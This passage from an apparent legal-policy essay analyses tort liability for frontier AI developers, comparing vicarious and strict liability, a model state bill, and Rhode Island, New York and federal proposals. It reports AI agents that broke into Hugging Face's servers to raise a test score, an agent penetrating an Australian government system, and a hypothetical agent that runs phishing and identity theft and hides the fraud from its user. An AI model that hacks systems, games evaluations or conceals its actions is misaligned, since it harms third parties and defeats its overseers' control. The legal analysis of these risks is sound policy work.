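His alternative therefore needs two changes in the law. For victims of data theft, the new duty matters more than the presumption. Courts would also have to apply that duty to agents that a developer is still testing and has not released.

### Why a developer does not answer for its agents as an employer

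If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay even if it had hired, trained and instructed him carefully. Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. As Weil explains, this rule doesn't cover AI agents because they are neither employees nor legal persons with duties in tort, so they commit no tort for which the company could be liable. In his view, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't cover them either, because it applies to those who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, and Congress wrote it with humans in mind.

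A court or legislature would have to treat an AI system as capable of committing a tort, and its developer or user as the employer. Even then, the employer would be liable only for conduct connected with the job. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm at the door but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks the Hugging Face agents resemble the bouncer at the door, since they were pursuing the high test score that OpenAI wanted.

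An AI agent that accidentally acquired its own goal in training would be more like the bouncer who walked off. Vicarious liability would then fail in the kind of case that most worries supporters of the ultrahazardous label.

Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in holding that an AI agent committed an intentional wrong, because a system that pursues goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. He finds it much harder to call a model negligent. A court might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but once most doctors use the model, their error rate includes its errors, so the model can never fall below the standard.

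Ramakrishnan also expects vicarious liability to distort safety decisions. A developer could prevent misuse by training its model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities. If the developer were liable whenever the model's behavior fell below a standard of care, it would have some reason to choose refusal training even when identity checks would work better. He would rather have courts judge the developer's own conduct, which includes its decisions about both precautions.

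### What companies would reveal, and what they would avoid learning

A negligence plaintiff has a strong reason to find out what happened inside the company. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and studies suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. Under strict liability, the plaintiff can win without investigating the company's decisions, so the public may learn less about them.

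His own malfunction rule has the same drawback to some extent. He accepts this partly because plaintiffs would still look for shocking facts that might win them punitive damages. The Raine family's claim that OpenAI rushed a launch is the kind of allegation he has in mind. He also thinks it is wrong to make a victim with a strong case pay for an investigation mainly for the public's benefit.

But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting risks, for fear that the record will later help a plaintiff. A developer can't claim ignorance of a danger that its own tests revealed. Ramakrishnan adds that companies that make other dangerous products often test them because regulators may punish the companies if they don't, and that AI developers face much less of this pressure.

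Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough records reduce a responsible company's liability. They rely partly on research into the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can do this. This research is fairly weak evidence about AI developers, because nuclear operators also answer to a regulator that can demand records whether or not those records help the company.

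Strict liability could encourage some kinds of testing that negligence law would not. Suppose a developer suspects a flaw that will cause $50 million of expected harm, and a cheap test would let it find and repair the flaw for $15 million. Under strict liability it would test, because $15 million is less than $50 million. Under negligence, suppose there is a one in five chance that a jury would blame it for not testing. Its expected liability without the test is then $10 million, which is less than the $15 million, so it would not test. If it tested and left the flaw unrepaired, it would almost certainly be liable, perhaps for punitive damages too. Negligence would lead it to test only if the chance of blame for not testing were above 30 per cent.

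In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues listed strict liability for certain risks among the possible solutions to this problem. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, has since called it a partial solution at most, because juries would still award more against a company that had known of the danger. He also argues that strict liability makes evidence of *causation* more damaging to the company, because causation is most of what the victim needs to prove.

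A careful developer can admit under negligence law that an agent was its own and still defend itself, but under strict liability that admission comes close to settling the case. Strict liability therefore gives developers more reason to keep quiet or to keep fewer logs. The Hugging Face break-in suggests how much a victim could depend on the developer coming forward. Weil notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without working out whose model had attacked it, and that OpenAI told it the answer five days after it announced the break-in.

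Ramakrishnan also argues that victims will find it harder to trace an attack to a downloaded open-weight model than to one that runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can log its use. This gives developers a reason to prefer open-weight release, the riskier form, under both negligence and strict liability. A jury in a negligence case could at least treat that choice as careless, whereas strict liability has no similar way to discourage it.

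Strict liability gives a company more reason to look for dangers it can fix, while negligence makes it less costly for a careful company to admit to problems. But neither rule requires a company to run tests, keep logs or warn victims.

### Whether liability should come first

van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should have a subsidiary role. If they had to choose between lawsuits and administrative regulation, they would probably choose regulation, meaning safety standards that officials enforce before anyone is hurt, and perhaps licences for the most dangerous work. Lawsuits take years, and because most of them settle, judges get few chances to clarify the law. Some harms, such as interference in an election, don't fit tort law at all.

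They also worry that the threat of being sued may do least to deter the companies with the worst judgment. A company that underestimates the danger of its model expects to pay little in damages, so it may be among the most eager to go ahead. A regulation would bind these companies whatever they believed about the danger.

Still, they wouldn't abolish liability once regulation arrived. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A developer that broke a safety rule would have a weak defence against a negligence claim, while one that followed the rule would have some evidence of care but no guaranteed protection.

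Weil would instead rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps, because the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, so they will make some rules too strict and others too lax. A jury deciding on damages at least knows how the system failed, while a regulator has to estimate the danger earlier and with less information. To address the worry about overconfident companies, he proposes compulsory insurance, which he admits is partly a form of advance regulation.

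He also argues that no regulator could write rules that would make very capable models safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability, because nobody yet knows how to make them safe. This is a good argument against rules that prescribe how to build a safe model, but a much weaker one against rules that require developers to test for known dangers, keep logs and report break-ins, since an official can write those without knowing how to align a model. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article calls for roughly this kind of oversight, by government bodies or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Weil could accept such rules and still put liability first, because a victim also needs to know whose agent attacked her to use strict liability.

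## How bills would write the label into law

A legislature can settle most of the questions that make judges hesitate by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, defining which companies the law covers and listing the harms they must pay for. The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would do all three, though no state is known to have enacted it by December. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers pay for some of the same accidents without calling their work ultrahazardous.

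### What the model bill provides

Tsalidis wrote the bill for any state to adopt. Section 5 declares "the development, training, and release of a frontier AI model" an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law. A plaintiff would therefore not have to show that the danger remains after reasonable care, or that the activity is uncommon. The developer would be strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" its model causes, even if the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

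These rules cover a company that has done a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and controls a frontier model. The 10^26 figure is in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two domains, such as language and planning, and could cause a catastrophe.

The bill applies the computing threshold to the company, although Tsalidis's summary describes it as applying to the model. Once a company has done one training run that meets the threshold, its smaller models are also covered if they are dangerous enough. This partly solves the problem that a small new model can be as capable as a large old one, but a new company that reached the same capabilities with less computing power would still not be covered.

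The bill counts four kinds of harm as catastrophic:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

The deaths or injuries can come from a single event or add up over any twelve months across all of one developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months.

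If one frontier developer builds on another's model, both are jointly and severally liable, and whichever pays the victim can recover part of the money from the other based on how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version for five years after release.

The bill exempts everyone except the developer, including companies that deploy or resell a model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, unless they are under common control with the developer. Those exempted can still be liable under other laws. The exemption should make cloud providers less likely to stop serving frontier developers, the way polymer suppliers stopped selling to the makers of medical implants. The bill also bars developers from using arbitration clauses or liability waivers to keep victims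 out of court, and from making customers cover the damages by contract.

The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims of a $200 billion accident could win a judgment against a company that has only $5 billion to pay it. The ban on shifting liability might even interfere with voluntary insurance. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, and a liability insurance policy does this. A court would probably conclude that the ban protects customers and does not apply to insurers, but an explicit exemption for insurance would remove the doubt.

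The declaration is also ambiguous about smaller harms. According to the summary, frontier development is ultrahazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm, but section 5 declares the activity abnormally dangerous without that condition. Section 8 preserves all existing common-law claims. Someone injured by an escaped agent in a small accident could therefore argue that the legislature has already classified the activity as abnormally dangerous, so the ordinary common-law rule makes the developer strictly liable to her too. The developer would reply that the bill's stated purpose mentions only catastrophic harm. A legislature that adopted the bill should specify which reading applies, because small accidents are far more common than catastrophes.

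### Four accidents under the model bill

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall below every threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the agents copied files without causing anything close to $1 billion of damage. Hugging Face might argue that its servers were critical infrastructure, but it would also have to show significant disruption. Weil called the harm "non-catastrophic" and compensable. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that, as of November, no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The bill would therefore have left victims of these incidents with the claims they already had, unless a court accepted the broader reading of the declaration.

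The bill would change much more for victims of a large attack with an open-weight model. Suppose a developer releases a model, a small firm modifies it, and in the fourth year after release criminals use the modified version to destroy $2 billion of industrial equipment. The developer would have to pay if such an attack was reasonably foreseeable, because the damage is above $1 billion and the attack came within five years of the release. The developer's own public warnings about hacking would make it hard to deny that the attack was foreseeable. The bill would exempt the small firm because it never did a large enough training run, but the owners of the equipment could still sue it for negligence.

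If the firm that modified the model were also a frontier developer, the owners could collect the full $2 billion from either company. If they collected it from the original developer and a court found the second company 70 per cent responsible, the original developer could recover $1.4 billion, provided the second company could pay. If the $2 billion were stolen money and lost sales instead of damaged equipment, the victims might have to prove that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill also doesn't specify whether a customer who lost only income during such a disruption could sue, so Cardozo's worry about unlimited claims remains.

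The clause on open weights overrides the reasoning in *Burkett*, under which a developer escapes liability by giving up control. But the clause is still more lenient on publishing a model than the bill is on hosting one. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers is also liable for unforeseeable catastrophes, with no five-year limit. A court might apply that stricter rule to published models, because the bill's definition of the chain of developers includes companies that release weights. If the court didn't, developers would still have some incentive to publish.

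The catastrophe bill would not cover a single death after bad advice from a chatbot. For such cases, the Future of Life Institute published a companion, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which would make frontier models "products" under existing state law. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The family would have to prove that the model was defective, and a court would consider the means of human control, the safety protocols and the testing before release. Companies that distribute or deploy the model could share the liability, whereas the catastrophe bill exempts them.

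If 100 people die after similar advice within twelve months, however, the catastrophe bill appears to cover all the deaths. They need only have been caused by one developer's models. For a company with a billion users, 100 deaths is one for every ten million users. A company with ten million users would reach the threshold only if its chatbot were a hundred times as deadly. The yearly count therefore depends as much on how many users a company has as on how dangerous its product is.

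The bill's 100-death threshold also creates a sudden jump in liability. At $10 million a life, the first 99 deaths cost the developer nothing under the bill, and the hundredth makes it liable for $1 billion. Lives that the chatbot saves don't reduce the count, so if its good medical advice prevented a thousand deaths in the same year, the developer would still owe the $1 billion. Ramakrishnan sees this problem in strict liability for general-purpose systems, and limiting the bill to "catastrophic" harm doesn't solve it.

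The families might find it hard to prove that the threshold had been met, because each would have to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths, most of them probably in families it didn't know. A class action or a state attorney general could assemble the cases more easily. The bill gives victims six years after discovering an injury to sue, which leaves time for a pattern to emerge.

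Legislatures have good reason to count some deaths together, because if a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims may die in different places over many months. A legislature could cover that case by adding up only deaths that result from the same attack or loss of control. Unrelated mistakes by a chatbot would then remain a matter for negligence and products liability, however many users the chatbot had.

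### Rhode Island and New York

Weil helped design state bills that base liability on what the AI system does instead of on the danger of building it. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of an agent that a user tells to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the fraud so well that a careful user would neither prevent nor detect it. Under the bills, the victims could sue the developer without identifying a precaution it should have taken.

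The New York State Assembly's bill, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), provides that developers "shall be strictly liable, regardless of the degree of care they exercised", subject to two main conditions. First, the model must have caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". Second, the conduct must be something that was "neither intended nor could have been reasonably anticipated" by the user or any intermediary that modified the model.

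The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) has the same structure but omits the word "strictly", providing that developers "shall be liable, regardless of the degree of care they exercised". Its second condition also differs, requiring that the conduct be "neither intended nor a consequence of negligence" by the user or intermediary.

Neither bill declares an activity abnormally dangerous, so a court would not need to examine residual risk or common usage. The liability is closer to an employer's responsibility for an employee than to a blaster's responsibility for flying rock. A developer pays nothing if its model behaved as a careful person would have, even if building the model was extremely dangerous. For torts that depend on intention, both bills let a jury presume that the system had the state of mind the jury would infer if a person had acted the same way. The developer can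 rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

The three bills differ as follows:

| | Model bill | Rhode Island, 2026 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million |
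| Minimum harm | Catastrophic | None | None |
| A criminal deliberately misuses the model | Developer liable | Developer not liable | Developer not liable |
| The victim is the model's user | Covered if the harm is catastrophic | Covered | Not covered |
| The model did as well as a careful human | No defence | Defeats every claim, including negligence | Defeats strict liability only |

The state bills would treat the four accidents differently. Neither New York's bill nor Rhode Island's would cover the $2 billion attack, because the criminals intended it. New York's would also exclude a user's death after bad advice, but Rhode Island's might cover it if a person who gave the same advice would have been negligent. Because there is no minimum harm, a hundred deaths would be a hundred separate cases.

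Both bills may let a developer escape their rules in a case like the July break-in. Breaking into a company's servers would be a crime if a person did it, so the first condition is easy to meet. But OpenAI was using its own model. If a developer testing a model counts as its "user", it could try to escape New York's rule by arguing that it could have anticipated the attack, or Rhode Island's by arguing that it was negligent. Either argument would help the victim with an ordinary negligence claim, but a company that lost only data might not have one. Excluding the developer from the definition of "user" would fix this problem.

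Rhode Island's bill improves on New York's by replacing "reasonably anticipated" with "negligence". After the summer of 2026, almost any user could anticipate that an agent might sometimes hack into a stranger's computer. Under New York's wording, developers would face less risk of liability as such behaviour became better known. Under Rhode Island's, a user who knows of the danger and takes sensible precautions isn't negligent, so the developer remains liable.

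Rhode Island's new text is less carefully drafted in other ways. Its predecessor, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), set the same computing threshold for newly trained models as New York's bill and covered only injuries to people who were not using the model. The 2026 version drops both limits, so a student who fine-tunes a small model would count as a developer. It also no longer requires the injury to be one that ordinary negligence law recognises, which might help a victim of data theft. The defences still refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines.

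One of those defences could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Under H 8052, a developer would escape all liability, including under the common law, if its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Suppose a company carelessly skips its safety tests, and its medical chatbot makes a fatal mistake that a competent doctor might also have made. Today the family could sue the company for negligence, but H 8052 would block that claim. In New York's bill and the earlier Rhode Island one, the defence applies only to strict liability, so the family could still sue for negligence.

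None of these bills has become law. The Rhode Island House Judiciary Committee recommended on 26 March 2026 that H 8052 be held for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Committees had made the same recommendation for the 2025 House version on 11 February and the 2025 Senate version on 18 March, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025). Alex Bores introduced the New York bill in June 2025, and it went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). No later action on any of them is known.

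Business groups opposed the Rhode Island bill. TechNet (2026), a network of about 100 technology companies, wrote that strict liability usually applies to inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. It preferred negligence, with defences for companies that take reasonable care or follow recognised safety frameworks. It also claimed that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety. That is mostly wrong, because a developer that has to pay for every accident saves money by preventing them. TechNet argued more persuasively that the human standard of care is hard to apply to a model that does many different jobs.

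The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected that the original developer has little or no control over how others use its model. This objection is serious for open-weight models, but it has less force when the developer hosts the model and none when the developer itself is testing it. The coalition also described the bill as limited to people who don't use the model, which was true of the 2025 text but no longer is.

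### Who supports which kind of liability

By October 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had endorsed holding AI companies liable. So had David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. The *New York Times*, in an article reprinted by The Indian Express, called them an unlikely coalition. None of the three is reported to have endorsed strict liability, which is much harder to agree on because it makes a company liable even when it was careful. Khan wrote of "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products" and of "laws already on the books", which suggests she had negligence and products liability in mind.

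The main bill in Congress about rogue agents would also base liability on fault. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.

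This bill would help Hugging Face more than the Future of Life Institute's would. It builds on the federal hacking statute, which doesn't require 100 deaths or a damaged building. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it, so a court would mostly have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable. But a developer with excellent safeguards would still owe nothing, and the victim of its agent would bear the loss.

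Other proposals follow products liability or negligence. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft of March 2026, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In October, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, circulated a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). No bill in Congress is known to use the ultrahazardous label.

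New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for any injury to a user, even if the providers had "exercised all reasonable care". Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that the bill passed its first committee on 19 October and went to the appropriations committee. Its liability rule would cover a case in which one user dies, which the model bill leaves out, but would not cover a stranger whose servers an agent had attacked.

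No leading developer is known to support strict liability. In an interview quoted in a *New York Times* editorial that DT Next reprinted, Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". His remark resembles the argument from external benefits, but it doesn't settle who should pay, because a company could accept that accidents will happen and still compensate the victims.

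Anthropic has proposed regulation instead. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model, with a judge's approval, if it posed an imminent risk of causing over $1 billion of damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These thresholds resemble the model bill's, but Anthropic's draft would use them to stop a model before a catastrophe, while the model bill would mainly make the developer pay afterwards. Published accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no new right for victims to sue.

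### Suits and investigations

Lawyers are also testing existing law. Besides the cases over the break-ins, OpenAI faces a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to the editorial reprinted by DT Next. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the attack. The model bill and the Rhode Island and New York bills would not help her, because the shooting was far below the catastrophe threshold and, on her account, the user intended the harm.

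On 30 September, an FTC investigation into possible liability for harm to consumers became public. The next day, California's attorney general said that the state had served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, about six weeks before he sued the company. OpenAI has also apologised after its product penetrated an Australian government system. An Australian official said that liability in such cases should depend on the intent of whoever created or directed the agent. Under that standard, a developer could easily avoid liability when its agent has disobeyed it.

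Legal experts quoted in a *New York Times* article, reprinted by The Indian Express, thought a developer could be negligent if its agent hacked another company during a test, especially if employees had already raised concerns. They were less sure about open models, which other people can change. Calo added that a negligence case would be difficult if a model behaved harmfully in a new way, because negligence depends on what the company could foresee. After the summer's incidents, it is much harder for a developer to argue that it could not foresee hacking by escaped agents.

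Developers sued over what a chatbot wrote have two further defences. One is the First Amendment's protection of speech, which a federal court in Florida declined to apply to Character.AI's output in 2025. The other is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for content their users post. In another case, the court has not yet decided whether Section 230 protects an AI company. Both defences apply very poorly when an agent breaks into a server, because the complaint is about what the agent did, not what it published. They could matter a great deal to the hundred families in the chatbot example, because a state statute can't override the Constitution or a federal law.

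### Whether Congress could override the states

Congress could also override the state bills directly. In 2025, the House considered a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, which did not become law. Weil argued against it in *The Case for AI Liability*, partly because he thinks strict liability causes little of the confusion that critics fear from fifty sets of state rules. Strict liability prescribes no safety procedures, so a company would not have to follow different ones in each state. He accepted that there was a case for a single federal liability rule, but not for removing state liability without replacing it. He is right about procedures, but different thresholds and defences would still make a company's expected damages vary by state.

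In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as blocking state laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office.

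A statute that declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous would almost certainly count as a law that targets AI. A judge who reached the same result under section 20 would be applying a rule that also covers dynamite, so a developer would have a harder time arguing that the rule targets AI. The label is easier to obtain from a legislature than from a court, but a federal override could also remove it more easily if it came from a legislature. The Rhode Island and New York bills would face much the same risk, since they apply only to AI developers.

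The later federal proposals look less threatening to state liability rules. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, a list that does not include tort law. Trahan and Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte's support, to override only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. A state that added strict liability to the federal duties would have a good argument that its law was more stringent.

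The November elections made a broad override less likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation on company liability. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, could veto it. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.
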